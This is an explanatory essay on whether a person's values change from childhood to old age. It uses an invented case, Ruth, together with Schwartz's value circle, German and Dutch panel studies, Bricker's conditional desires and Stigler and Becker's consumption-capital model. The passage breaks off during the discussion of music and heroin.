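# Whether a person's values stay fixed through life, and which of them moral reflection should start from

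## What a value is and what counts as a change in one

A person's values are the things she treats as worth caring about or living by across many situations, such as honesty, security or the welfare of her family. Few people at fifty care about quite the same things, in the same order, as they did at fifteen. This complicates moral reflection, which has to begin from some set of values, and a person who wonders whether she has changed for the better also needs a standard to judge the change by. She would most naturally use her present values for both, but it isn't clear why they should take priority, since she used to have others and will probably have others again. The problem belongs to ethics, the study of what is right, and to metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and what could make them correct. Much of what we know about how values change comes from psychology.

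In an invented case, Ruth's parents raised her to value obedience. At 25 she values independence. She rents her own flat, chooses her own work and resents advice. At 60 she values tradition, keeps the feasts her grandmother kept and worries that her children won't. She isn't confused or ill at any of these ages, and at each she could give reasons for what she cares about.

### Values, preferences, desires and traits

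Psychologists use the word "value" a little more strictly than most people do. Their most widely used account is Shalom Schwartz's, which Steinert (2023) describes in *Psychology and Value*. On this account, a value is an emotionally charged belief that a goal is worth pursuing. It motivates action and applies in every relevant situation, not just one. People judge their own and others' conduct by their values, mostly without noticing. They also rank their values, because values compete. For example, someone who loves driving and wants to stay solvent has to trade one against the other.

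A person's value set is the values she holds at one time together with their relative importance, so two people who hold the same values but rank them differently have different value sets. Ruth may well have cared a little about tradition at 25.

A value also differs from a goal in the everyday sense of something to reach and tick off, a point Steinert credits to the psychologist Kurt Lewin. People who value fairness can't finish achieving it, but it guides them as they pursue concrete goals, such as an equal split of an inheritance.

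A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences treats as a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y". Ruth at 25 prefers a small flat of her own to a large room in her parents' house. She values independence, which helps explain this preference, though a shorter walk to work might explain it too. Preferences also change with information in a way that values need not. If Ruth learns that the flat is damp, she may come to prefer the room without any change in what she values.

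A desire is a state of wanting something. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Nora wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, feel the urge to if she doesn't, enjoy the thought of it and keep thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes the state a desire. The most common answer is the disposition to act. But on any of their theories, Nora can want tea without thinking it is something to live by.

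Desires and values can conflict. A person woken at night by a drunken reveller wants to yell out of the window, but also wants not to act on that desire. Philosophers call the second want a second-order desire, which is a desire about one's own desires. The broader term "second-order attitude" covers any attitude towards one's own desires or values. The person may want to hold back only because he is afraid that a rock will come through the window. Or he may want to hold back because he cares about being civil and tolerant, in which case a value is restraining a desire.

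Personality traits are lasting tendencies to think, feel and act in certain ways. According to Steinert, traits describe what people are like, while values describe what they find important. A timid man can value courage above nearly everything else. People also treat their values, unlike their traits, as reasons for what they do. "I'm shy" may explain why someone kept quiet at a meeting, but it doesn't justify the silence, whereas "I had promised to keep it confidential" offers a reason for it.

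Values can also be final or instrumental. A person values something finally when she values it for its own sake, and instrumentally when she values it as a means to something else. The same thing can matter to someone in both ways. The encyclopedia's entry on desire gives the case of a father who wants his child to do well partly for the child's sake and partly because he would otherwise lose sleep. A purely instrumental value would stop mattering once it stopped being useful. If Ruth as a girl prized obedience only because it kept the peace at home, then leaving home would end her interest in it without changing anything she cared about for its own sake. If she thought a good daughter obeys whether or not it is useful, then something she valued for its own sake had to change before she could prize independence at 25.

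Milton Rokeach, whose work Schwartz built on, used the term "instrumental values" differently from philosophers. He meant preferable ways of behaving, such as politeness and courage, and contrasted them with "terminal" values, which are desirable end-states such as self-respect. Courage is instrumental on his list even for the many people who value it for its own sake, though in the philosophers' sense they hold it as a final value. The philosophers' sense is the useful one for judging change, because it distinguishes a person who has found a better means from one who has come to care about something else.

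### Replacement, development and refinement

Nora Ammann's *Premise one* (2023), an essay in a series on value change, sorts changes into three kinds and gives an example of each.

Anna used to eat meat, but she comes to think that animals matter morally and becomes a vegetarian. Ammann calls this replacement, meaning that a new value takes the place of an older one on the same issue. The change in diet doesn't by itself show a change in value, since Anna could have given up meat on her doctor's orders without changing her view of animals. Bob values courage, and he comes to value compassion as well. This is development, because he gains a value without giving one up. Clara used to think that honesty meant not knowingly saying false things. Later she sees that a person can deceive others without saying anything literally false, and her idea of honesty widens to rule that out too. Ammann calls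 this refinement.

*A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) takes up an older scheme by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, which counts acquisition and abandonment among the ways a society's values change. Abandonment is worth including for individuals too, because a person can stop caring about something, such as her standing in the neighbourhood, and put nothing in its place. The definition of *value change* from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, includes changes in how people prioritise their values and explicitly covers change over one person's lifetime.

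In Schwartz's theory, a person's values can change only in priority. He holds that there are ten basic values and that they are universal, so nobody ever acquires a new one, as van de Poel (2022) points out in *Understanding value change*. On this view, Bob always valued compassion to some degree, and it has moved up his ranking. This describes Bob's change well enough but fits Clara's badly, since she may rank honesty where she always did and yet now condemn things she used to do with a clear conscience. Van de Poel notes that a more sociological notion of value, on which values are ideas shared in a group, allows for both new values and new meanings of old ones. Since a value set includes the relative importance of its members, it makes sense to say that it changes whenever a value is gained, dropped, swapped, redefined or moved in the ranking.

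Whether Ruth returned to her childhood values can depend on how broadly we describe them. The *Schwartz Value Theory* arranges the ten values in a circle, with self-direction (roughly, independence) on the side called openness to change, and tradition, conformity and security on the opposite side, called conservation. Schwartz (2022) characterises openness by independence of thought and action and readiness for change, and conservation by order. Obedience fits most naturally under conformity. So Ruth crosses the circle between childhood and 25, and by 60 she has crossed most of the way back. But at 60 she keeps her grandmother's feasts because she loves them, not because she is told to, and she might refuse an order she would have followed at ten. Someone who looked only at the broad division would miss this difference and report that she had returned to the values of her upbringing.

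Ammann also offers two marks of a genuine change in values. The change must make a substantial difference to how the person reasons and behaves, judged against everything she values, and she must have been able to develop differently. Clara could instead have come to care about whether people act honestly from good character or only from duty, formed a view on white lies, or decided how far out of her way she must go to avoid misleading anyone. Her actual path was one of several sensible ways to refine a concern for honesty. If it had been inevitable, an objector could say that nothing new had come about and a fixed, hidden value had merely unfolded. Acting under threat doesn't count as a change in values either, because a man who does something at gunpoint against everything he believes in still has the same values.

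The test depends on what "could have" means. In a strict enough sense, perhaps nothing could have gone otherwise, so Ammann adds the qualification "in the relevant sense" and admits that this passes over a good deal. The workable reading is that different experiences, or different ideas at the right moment, would have led the same person to different values. Even so, the test seems too strict for some purposes. Suppose that ageing alone pushed everyone towards tradition, whatever they had lived through. Ruth's turn at 60 would then fail the test, yet she would still care about different things at 60 than at 25, and would still have to decide which to judge by. The test is more useful as a challenge to the claim that all change is the unfolding of fixed values than as a condition for calling something a change at all.

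### When an earlier and a later self really disagree

A change in what someone wants doesn't always put her in conflict with her earlier self. *Prudence* (1980), a paper by the philosopher Phillip Bricker on how to make the most of one's life as a whole, explains why. It distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence, which a person wants satisfied only if she still has them, from desires that are not. Bricker credits the distinction to Derek Parfit. "Earlier self" and "later self" here mean only the same person at two times.

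Bricker's example is a man in a restaurant who is about to order a huge meal and wants dessert after it. He may not realise that by the time he finishes the meal, he will no longer want dessert. As he orders, does he prefer to get the dessert anyway? Bricker takes preferences to range over entire worlds, that is, complete ways things could go, which include what the diner will want later as well as what he will eat. So "dessert or no dessert?" is an incomplete comparison. One has to ask it twice, once for the case where he still wants dessert and once for the case where he doesn't.

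| What the diner's desire is like as he orders | If he still wants dessert later | If he no longer wants it later |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional on his still having it | Dessert above no dessert | No dessert above dessert |
| Not conditional on his still having it | Dessert above no dessert | Dessert above no dessert |

A man wants dessert before a meal but no longer wants it afterward. If his earlier desire was conditional on still wanting dessert after the meal, he already agreed that he should go without it if he didn't, so his earlier and later preferences don't conflict. They conflict only if the earlier desire was unconditional, because he then preferred having dessert even if he would no longer want it.

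Few people want dessert regardless of whether they will still want it when it arrives. Bricker contrasts this with a man who has spent his whole life producing a masterpiece that will bring him fame after his death. He finishes it, falls mortally ill and then soberly stops caring about posthumous fame, so that he now prefers not to publish. Bricker supposes that if someone had asked him in his youth whether to leave the decision to his altered later self, he would have refused outright, because he wanted the work published whatever he might come to feel about it. The two selves disagree about the same thing, whether to publish the manuscript, and describing the case more fully would not remove the disagreement. The case does not settle how much weight the earlier desire should have.

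A desire can depend on some other condition without being conditional in Bricker's sense. The encyclopedia's entry on desire gives the example of wanting a beer later if one isn't too tired. If the person is wide awake later but no longer wants a beer, his earlier desire, taken literally, is still a desire for him to have one. Only the proviso "if I still want it" removes the conflict.

As with the dessert, people mostly want to satisfy a taste only for as long as they have it, but values are often different. A person who cares about honesty doesn't usually want to be honest only while she cares about it. Suppose that Ruth, at 25, wants to be running her own life at 60, answering to nobody. She may want this only if it still matters to her by then, in which case her later self can keep the old customs without going against her earlier wishes. Or she may dread becoming a keeper of customs,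 and dread it more on hearing that she'll be happy as one, and then her earlier and later selves are in conflict. Someone who saw only what Ruth did at each age couldn't tell which case was hers without asking her at 25 what she wants for a later self who disagrees with her.

### Where Ruth starts and what she judges by

Changes in values pose a problem for choices with long consequences. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a blog post on such choices, begins with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. What she should do depends on how likely rain is and how much she minds getting wet or carrying things. That is simple as long as she minds the same things throughout. But someone deciding whether to become a parent may expect the child to change what she cares about. She then has to ask which values to consult: the ones she holds when she decides, the ones she will hold while she lives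 with the result, or something else.

The question of which values moral reflection should start from can be about a person's starting set or about her standard. Suppose Ruth, at 25, is thinking about how she ought to live. Her starting set is the values from which her thinking begins, and independence will most likely be near the top of it. Her standard is whatever she uses to decide whether a change in her values would be for the better. Her present values could serve as both, but the standard could also be the values she has given up, the ones she will come to hold, some combination drawn from her whole life, the way in which a change comes about, or the values she would end up with after thinking long and well.

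The same starting values can go with very different verdicts on a later change. At 25, Ruth starts from independence. If she judges by her present values, her later turn to tradition is a loss, however pleasant it may prove. If she judges by how a change comes about, she can't condemn it yet. It might follow from years of family life and a good deal of thought, or from loneliness and a persistent preacher, and she would judge the two differently.

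Ruth at 60 starts from different values than her younger self, but the two could use the same standard, for instance that a change is sound if she made it knowingly and without pressure. They could then agree that her turn to tradition was sound while one of them loved the result and the other hated it. So even if Ruth must begin from what she cares about now, we need a further argument to show that she must also judge by it.

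## How values change from childhood to old age

Ruth is invented, and few real lives divide so neatly into obedience, independence and tradition. Measuring how much people's values change requires asking the same people the same questions over many years. Psychologists were slow to do this, partly because they assumed that adult values hardly change, and most of the long surveys have appeared only in the last few years.

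### Schwartz's circle and its questionnaires

Almost all of these surveys use Schwartz's theory of ten universal values, which he arranges in a circle with two axes. On the axis that Ruth crosses, openness to change is opposite conservation. Openness includes self-direction and stimulation, which is the wish for excitement and novelty. On the other axis, self-enhancement (power and achievement) is opposite self-transcendence. Self-transcendence covers benevolence, or care for people close to oneself, and universalism, or concern for all people and for nature. The tenth value, hedonism, sits between openness and self-enhancement.

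Values next to each other in the circle usually favour the same action, while values on opposite sides conflict. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues describe an employee whose superior asks for something she objects to. Complying serves conformity and security but goes against self-direction, and refusing does the reverse. Someone could value both freedom and obedience without contradiction, but she would keep facing this conflict, so most people come to favour one side of the circle. Schwartz later divided the circle into nineteen narrower values.

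*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu et al.) describes two questionnaires that Schwartz and his colleagues use to measure values. The Schwartz Value Survey lists 57 terms, and people rate each from -1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Because children find such abstract terms hard, the Portrait Values Questionnaire instead describes imaginary people, such as a woman who wants others to recognise her achievements, and respondents rate how much each one resembles them on a six-point scale.

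Some people rate everything as important, so researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each of her ratings. The adjusted scores show how important each value is to her relative to the others, so a score can fall even if she cares about that value as much as before. Suppose that Ruth, after having children, rates nine of the ten values one point higher and independence the same. Her average rises by 0.9, so her adjusted score for independence falls by 0.9.

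### Why a group can change while its members keep their places

Values can be called "stable" because a group gives them the same importance on average over time, or because people keep their places relative to one another. A rise or fall in the group's average is called mean-level change. Keeping the same relative places is called rank-order stability, and researchers express it as a correlation, where 1 means that everyone kept their place and 0 means that the earlier order does not help predict the later one. The table gives four imaginary people's ratings of tradition at 25, and two ways their ratings might look at 45.

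| | At 25 | At 45, if all shift together | At 45, if they change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Cleo | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Dan | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Group average | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Correlation with ratings at 25 | | 1 | 0 |

If all four people's scores shift by the same amount, the correlation between their earlier and later scores is perfect even though everyone has changed. If they swap scores, the average stays at 3.5 while each person moves by one or two points. A researcher therefore needs both the correlation and the average to detect both kinds of change.

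Correlations also fall short of 1 because questionnaires are imprecise. Bardi and Goodwin warn in *The Dual Route to Value Change* that one value can look less stable than another merely because its questions measure it less reliably. Bardi and colleagues report that in groups going through no particular upheaval, repeat ratings correlated at around 0.90 after a month and 0.60 after two years.

If a survey in 2020 finds that people of seventy rate tradition higher than people of twenty, the older group may have come to value it as they aged, or they may have valued it since the 1950s, when most people around them did. The second possibility is called a cohort effect, a cohort being the people born in the same years. Researchers can rule it out by following the same people over time, but those people also live through the same historical events, which may change their values. This is called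 a period effect. For example, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Finnish pupils and students rated security higher than matched groups had done before, and the ratings later went back down. A study that ran only from 2000 to 2002 might have attributed the rise to growing older.

No statistical method can fully separate the effects of age, cohort and period, because a person's age is always the date (period) minus their year of birth (cohort). In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu address this by omitting answers from the pandemic year 2020 and adjusting for unemployment and economic growth, which reduces period effects but does not remove them.

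Even specialists can confuse differences between older and younger people with changes in the same people over time. Taciano Milfont and colleagues followed New Zealanders for three years. According to Smallenbroek and Stanciu, older people in that study rated conservation higher than younger people did, but individuals rated it lower over the three years. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, summarise the same study as finding that individuals moved towards conservation.

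### Childhood and adolescence

Children as young as five can recognise values and tell them apart, according to earlier work that Leijen and colleagues review. Ordering values as Schwartz describes is a further step, in which a child who cares a great deal about one value gives less weight to those opposite it. A girl who calls both obedience and doing as she likes supremely important can tell the two apart, but her values do little to help her decide what to do when her mother calls her in from play.

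In middle childhood, children adopt many of their priorities from the people who matter to them. Their ranking of values is easily changed, and researchers have recorded shifts within a few months, but it grows more stable as they get older. During middle childhood, self-transcendence and openness tend to become more important, while conservation and self-enhancement become less so. In early adolescence, self-enhancement begins to rise and openness keeps rising. Smallenbroek and Stanciu credit Cieciuch, Davidov and Algesheimer with the finding that boys' and girls' values already develop somewhat differently.

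The most detailed evidence on the later teens comes from *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2026), the first study to follow all nineteen of Schwartz's refined values over time. The researchers gave 465 high-school pupils the portrait questionnaire four times between the ages of 15 and 18. Dominance over others and concern for nature became more important relative to the other values, while benevolence, stimulation, hedonism and protecting one's public image became less important.

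Rank-order stability over the three years ranged from 0.30, for freedom to decide one's own actions, to 0.56, for keeping to rules. Squaring a correlation gives the share of later differences that earlier ones predict, so differences between pupils at 15 predicted only about 9 per cent of the differences at 18 for free action and about 31 per cent for keeping to rules. Ruth's independence is thus the kind of value on which a teenager's standing among peers changes most.

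The same pupils' whole rankings were more stable, with an average correlation of 0.66 between a pupil's earlier and later order of values. But much of that order is common to nearly everyone. When Vecchione and colleagues looked only at how each pupil's ranking differed from the typical one, the correlation dropped to 0.45. Three quarters of the pupils were boys. The study also followed only one cohort for three years, so it can't show whether concern for nature grew because of the pupils' age or because of something about those years.

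### The twenties

Values are markedly more stable by early adulthood. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) questioned 270 people three times, four years apart, starting when they were between 20 and 28. Rank-order stability averaged 0.69 over the first interval and 0.77 over the second. For three quarters of the participants, the correlation between their earlier and later rankings of their own values was above 0.45 over the first interval and above 0.61 over the second.

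Meanwhile, the group's average scores for conservation, self-transcendence and power rose, achievement fell, and openness stayed the same. Many others in the group would therefore have changed in the same way as a thirty-year-old who cared more about security than she used to, and she might not have moved up relative to her friends. The fall in achievement is a little surprising in people starting their careers, especially since power, which is next to it in the circle of values, rose.

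### From thirty to old age

Smallenbroek and colleagues used two German panels, which are surveys that return to the same people. The first began in 1985 among young people worried about nuclear war. The Berlin authorities wouldn't allow representative sampling through schools, so its researchers asked teachers and activists to hand out questionnaires. The survey added questions about values in 1999, and 242 people, then 28 years old on average, answered regularly until 2017.

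Conservation rose in this group from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale, or about four tenths of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people in a group differ). Self-transcendence rose by 0.22 and self-enhancement fell by 0.20. Openness fell from 4.76 to 4.58 in the participants' thirties and returned to 4.76 by their mid-forties. The researchers suspect that careers and young children left people little capacity for novelty during those years. Participants' scores in one survey correlated with their scores in the next, three and a half years later, at between 0.48 and 0.69.

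These people were highly educated peace activists, so the researchers turned to 7,833 West Germans born between 1966 and 1978, drawn from a survey representative of the German population. The survey rounds that asked about values ran from 1990, when these people were 21 on average, to 2016, when they were about 45. Conservation and self-transcendence again rose and self-enhancement fell. Openness also fell, by about 0.4 on a four-point scale, and levelled off only around 2010. Most of the change happened between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties. Only 22 per cent of the participants gave answers spanning the whole period, so the results at different ages come partly from different people.

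The rise in conservation is open to some doubt because of how the survey measured it. It used a list of life goals instead of Schwartz's questions. When the team gave this list and the portrait questionnaire to a separate group of 1,027 people, the goals fell into roughly the right parts of his circle. But the two goals that stood for conservation were a happy partnership and having children. Someone who becomes a parent at thirty will very likely rate having children higher than she did at twenty, even if she values custom and order no more than before. The activists' ratings of social order, politeness and respect for tradition also rose, which makes a real turn towards conservation more believable, but they were a small and unusual group.

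In both panels, roughly half of the variation in ratings came from the same people giving different answers in different years, which the averages don't show. Differences between people in their steady upward or downward trends accounted for only about 3 to 10 per cent of this variation. The rest combines real ups and downs with the imprecision of the questionnaires.

The Netherlands offers something rarer, two analyses of one panel that reach different conclusions.

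| | Leijen and colleagues | Smallenbroek and Stanciu |
|---|---|---|
| People included | 1,599 who answered all seven surveys | 10,860 who answered at least once |
| Ages | 16 to 84 at the start | 25 to 70 |
| Period | 2008 to 2020 | 2008 to 2019 |
| Birth groups compared | Four generations | Ten cohorts |
| Conclusion about adults | Mostly differences between generations; change mainly in the young | Few differences between cohorts; change continues into late adulthood |

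Leijen and colleagues found that Millennials, on average 21 years old at the start, came to care more about benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security over twelve years, and less about stimulation and power. Each older generation changed less, and the oldest, born before the end of the Second World War, hardly changed. However, the analysis included only 106 Millennials, and people who stay in a survey for twelve years, as everyone in the analysis did, may not be typical.

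Smallenbroek and Stanciu included people who had missed surveys and let the speed of change vary with age. They also found that values changed fastest among younger adults. Benevolence and conformity gained importance among younger people but lost importance in late adulthood, when the earlier decline of stimulation and achievement stopped. This contradicts the common view that people grow steadily more dutiful with age. Universalism rose at every age, by about 0.02 of a standard deviation a year, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation over the eleven years. Still, age, sex, cohort, time in the survey and economic conditions together explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in any value.

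Some of the disagreement probably comes from the survey questions. The Dutch panel uses Rokeach's older list of values, and the two teams sorted its items differently. Leijen and colleagues measured self-direction by independence, freedom, self-respect and creativity, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu used creativity and wisdom. In a joint check, *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* (2025), Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues obtained usable measures for eight of Schwartz's ten values, four of them from only one or two items. Tradition isn't among the eight, so we can't learn from this panel whether the Dutch turn to it at sixty, as Ruth did.

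Larger surveys exist, but they question each person only once. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) used data from 80,814 people aged 18 to 75 who took an online quiz that told them which *Star Wars* character they resembled. When the researchers predicted people's ages from their values, the four broad groups of values explained about 4 per cent of the differences in age, the ten values about 10 per cent, and the twenty separate questions about 12 per cent. The best version of their method could identify the older of two randomly chosen people from their answers about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

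Using separate questions matters because answers to questions that supposedly measure the same value can be linked to age in opposite directions. Both respect and proper behaviour count as conformity, but with the other answers held equal, people who stressed respect tended to be older and people who stressed behaving properly tended to be younger. Self-transcendence, which includes concern for others, was slightly higher among older people when the researchers plotted it against age alone, but was linked to being younger once they took the other three groups of values into account. Its apparent relationship with age therefore depends on the analysis. The average participant was 27, and some of the older ages had only a few dozen people. The study also followed nobody over time, so it describes differences between people of different ages and can't show how any of them changed.

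*Patterns of value change during the life span* (Gouveia, Vione and colleagues, 2015) has the same limit. It compared 36,845 Brazilians aged 12 to 65 and found substantial differences by age. Some of these were curved, so that a value could matter more in midlife than before or after. Conclusions about adults therefore depend mostly on the panel studies, which mainly cover Germany and the Netherlands.

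### Whether the formative years decide

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people form their values in youth and mostly keep them. On this view, often called the formative-years hypothesis, a society's values change mainly because older generations die and younger ones with different values replace them. If he is right, most people who hold traditional values at 60 already held them at 25.

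In the Dutch panel, the youngest generation valued hedonism most and the oldest least, and none of the four generations changed how much it valued hedonism over twelve years. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, who differ with Leijen and colleagues on other points, also found that younger cohorts valued it more. Someone who had surveyed the Dutch only once, in 2008, might have concluded that people value pleasure less as they age. Leijen and colleagues suggest instead that later generations value it more because they grew up richer and with more attention from their parents.

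The correlations also support Inglehart, once we allow for imprecise questionnaires. In the figures of Leijen and colleagues, rank-order stability averaged 0.53 after one year and 0.44 over the full twelve. Dutch respondents are unlikely to have changed their values drastically between 2008 and 2009 and then barely changed them until 2020. More plausibly, passing moods and imprecise answers account for most of the drop from 1 to 0.53, and lasting change accounts for the much smaller drop from 0.53 to 0.44. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, a study of a different set of value scales, likewise found that people's rankings on values were nearly as stable over three years as their rankings on personality traits.

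The shifts in average values are evidence against Inglehart's view. Both German panels show change well after age 25, and the larger Dutch analysis shows it in people's sixties. Generational replacement can't explain these shifts, because the researchers compared people with their own earlier answers. Period effects, such as those of the 2008 financial crisis, might explain them, but adults' values would still have changed.

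The evidence supports the hypothesis about when values change most, but not its claim that they then stop changing. People's rankings relative to one another become much more stable in their twenties, while the average person's values keep changing slowly for decades. Ruth's first change, from obedience to independence, happens in the years when such changes are common. The evidence doesn't rule out a full return across the circle by 60, but that would be a much larger change than the average in any of the panels.

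### What moves a person's values

Bardi and Goodwin argue that values resist change because people remember what agrees with their values, reinterpret what doesn't, and seldom think about their values in any depth. Something in a person's surroundings therefore has to trigger a change, which can happen automatically or through effort.

On the automatic route, a cue brings a value to mind without the person noticing. Chinese participants fluent in English who answered the questionnaire in English gave more weight to individualistic values than those who answered in Chinese. The effect of a single cue soon fades, but an immigrant who hears the new language every day receives the cue thousands of times, and her habits of interpretation may gradually shift. On the effortful route, a person notices that something challenges one of her values, thinks about it and revises her view. Just asking people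 to write down their reasons for a value can prompt this, because many find that they have few. Those who already have good reasons tend not to change their view. One long discussion may occasionally produce a lasting change, but usually the challenge has to recur.

Bardi and Goodwin list five things that set these processes going:

- Priming, the repeated cues just described.
- Adaptation to new circumstances. Employees whose jobs required them to direct their own work valued self-direction more ten years later. People tend to downgrade values they can't pursue, but security is an exception, since they want it more when they lack it.
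- Identification with a group. New employees moved towards their company's values as they spent time with mentors.
- The wish to be consistent. Rokeach had people rank their values and then told them that the ranking made them look, for instance, selfish. Many changed it, and how valid they thought the criticism was made little difference.
- Direct persuasion, which the two authors expect to work least often, because people resist open attempts to change something so central to them.

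Age might affect values only through the events that tend to come with it, such as a first job, a child or retirement. In a two-year study of Australian adults, Bardi and colleagues found that values changed more in people who had been through more life-changing events, and that age made only a marginal difference once the researchers accounted for these events. This helps explain why values change so much in people's twenties and thirties, when many of life's large changes happen. It also means that a move abroad or a bereavement at 65 could change someone's values more than the averages for her age would suggest. A parent who raises a child to be obedient influences the child's values in the same kinds of ways as a new country or employer would. Whether that makes the resulting values suspect is a moral question that surveys can't answer.

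Whatever causes one value to change, other values shift with it in an orderly way. Across four longitudinal studies in different countries, one of them with 811 high-school pupils, Bardi and colleagues found that when a value became more important to a person, its neighbours in the circle became slightly more important too, and the values opposite it became less so. Both of Vecchione's studies found the same pattern. The earlier example of the employee given an objectionable order helps explain it. If conformity and self-direction had both become more important to her, each such order would leave her more torn than the last, and eventually she would probably let one of the two values go.

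Part of this could be an artefact of the scoring. When researchers subtract each person's average from their scores, a gain for one value forces a loss somewhere else. But the loss tends to fall on the opposite side of the circle, which the arithmetic doesn't require. So Ruth's attachment to independence probably weakened as her love of tradition grew, rather than staying as strong as before.

### How people see their own past and future values

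People deciding about their own futures rely on what they remember caring about and what they expect to care about. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked some people how much their values had changed over the past ten years and others how much they expected their values to change over the next ten. The first group reported more change than the second predicted. The psychologists called this the end of history illusion, because people seemed to think they had already become their final selves.

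The comparison sets one group's memories against another group's forecasts, so it doesn't establish that people who predict little change are under an illusion. The same gap would appear if the forecasts were accurate and the memories exaggerated. We should also expect some gap if change slows after the mid-thirties, as the German panels suggest. A woman of 38 would then be right to expect less change in the next ten years than she saw in the last ten. She might still expect too little, but to show that, someone would have to record her forecast and question her again ten years later.

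In *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020) raise a different objection, that Quoidbach and his colleagues analysed only the amount of change, not its direction, and that none of their participants rated past, present and future values together. In Foad and colleagues' own four studies, 934 participants rated all three. In the first study, 124 British undergraduates, nearly all of them women, rated either the values on the axis from self-enhancement to self-transcendence or those on the axis from openness to conservation.

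These students expected their values to keep changing. They thought self-enhancement and openness would go on gaining importance at about the same rate as before, and self-transcendence would gain more slowly. They rated conservation as less important in the present than in either the past or the future, rather like Ruth, who left obedience behind and came to tradition later. But the researchers deliberately left "past" and "future" undated, so a student may have been thinking of five years back and forty ahead. That makes the result a poor test of a claim about ten years each way.

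Students who rated both wealth and equality, or both success and forgiveness, expected both values to matter more and more to them, although people who come to value one side of the circle more usually come to value the other less. Perhaps they expected this because nothing had yet forced them to choose. The fourth study found signs that older people were more aware of the conflict. In that study, the values people expected to hold also predicted what they intended to do, even after Foad and colleagues controlled for their present values. These expectations may therefore affect conduct whether or not they are accurate.

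### What a rating cannot show

All of this evidence consists of ratings. Bardi and Goodwin define a change in values as a change in how someone rates or ranks them on a questionnaire, which assumes that people know what they value. This definition suits a survey, but it doesn't distinguish final from instrumental values.

Two women could both rate success at 6 when they are thirty and at 3 when they are sixty-five, but for different reasons. One wanted a salary that would make her children secure, and her children now earn their own. The other wanted to be excellent at her work, whatever it paid, and no longer cares about that. Only the second has lost a final value. The decline of self-enhancement in the German panels could reflect any mixture of these two changes, so it doesn't show whether people's final values changed at all.

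A steady rating doesn't reliably show that a value has stayed the same, either. Clara, who came to see that one can deceive people without saying anything false, might have rated honesty at 7 both before and after, and a panel study would have counted her as unchanged. These questionnaires also didn't ask people whether they would want to live by a value even if they ceased to hold it. If Ruth rates independence at 7 when she is 25, that could mean she wants it for as long as it matters to her, or that she dreads ever living without it.

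## Whether deeper values stay fixed beneath the changes

When a woman rates success lower than she used to, a questionnaire can't show whether she has stopped valuing it for itself or only ever wanted it for the salary. So someone could accept every finding from the long surveys and still hold the fixed-ends view, on which people keep the same final values all their lives and change only their beliefs about how to serve them.

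Ammann rejects the view that deeper values stay fixed beneath the changes, but illustrates it with a yellow box. Someone who likes chocolates wants the box at hand because she believes there are some in it. When she finds it empty, she in a sense stops valuing it, but she likes chocolates as much as ever. Ammann's other example is harder to judge. Garry sets out to appreciate poetry and eventually comes to love it. He seems to have gained a value, but perhaps he has always wanted pleasure and has learned that poetry gives it to him.

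We can retell Ruth's life in the same way, with one final value that she serves in three ways. Suppose she has always wanted to belong somewhere. As a child she belonged by obeying. At 25 she belonged by living on her own, because her friends all did so and admired others who did. At 60 she has lost touch with most of those friends, and she belongs through the feasts, which bring her family back to her table.

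The view is attractive partly because it explains why people can usually give reasons for a change in what they care about, since they have learned something. It also fits the standard theory of rational choice, in which the test of a person's choices is how well they serve her values. As Ammann notes, a change in the values themselves can then only count as drift or as a failure of rationality. So if Ruth's turn to tradition was reasonable, she can only have changed her means. The view would also make it easy to choose a standard, because Ruth at 25 and Ruth at 60 would want the same thing and could settle their quarrel by finding out which way of life provides more of it.

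### Stigler and Becker on music and heroin

The boldest version comes from economics. Economists had usually stopped looking for explanations once they reached a difference in taste. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed instead that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They addressed apparent counterexamples, such as the economist Alfred Marshall's earlier observation that the more good music people hear, the more they want.

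Stigler and Becker reply that people don't want concerts or records as such. They want things that they produce for themselves out of what they buy, their time and their skills. In this case they want musical appreciation. In simplified form:

U = U(M, Z), where M = M(t, S)

Here U is how well the person satisfies her tastes, M is the appreciation she gets from music, and Z is everything else she wants. M depends on t, the time she gives to music, and on S, her "consumption capital", which is the skill she has built up through education and past listening. The function U never changes, but listening raises S, and the higher S is, the more she appreciates each hour of music.

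Suppose an hour of listening gives a woman one unit of appreciation at 20 and three units at 40. A unit that once took her an hour now takes twenty minutes, so she acquires more units, as she might buy more strawberries when the price drops. Whether she also spends more hours on music depends on how strongly she responds to the time saved per unit.

Heroin works the other way round, because each use reduces the euphoria the user will get from later doses. If a dose gives him ten units of euphoria at first but later only four, and he is unwilling to accept much less than ten, he may start taking two doses to get eight. He then takes twice as much heroin for less euphoria, though his tastes haven't changed.

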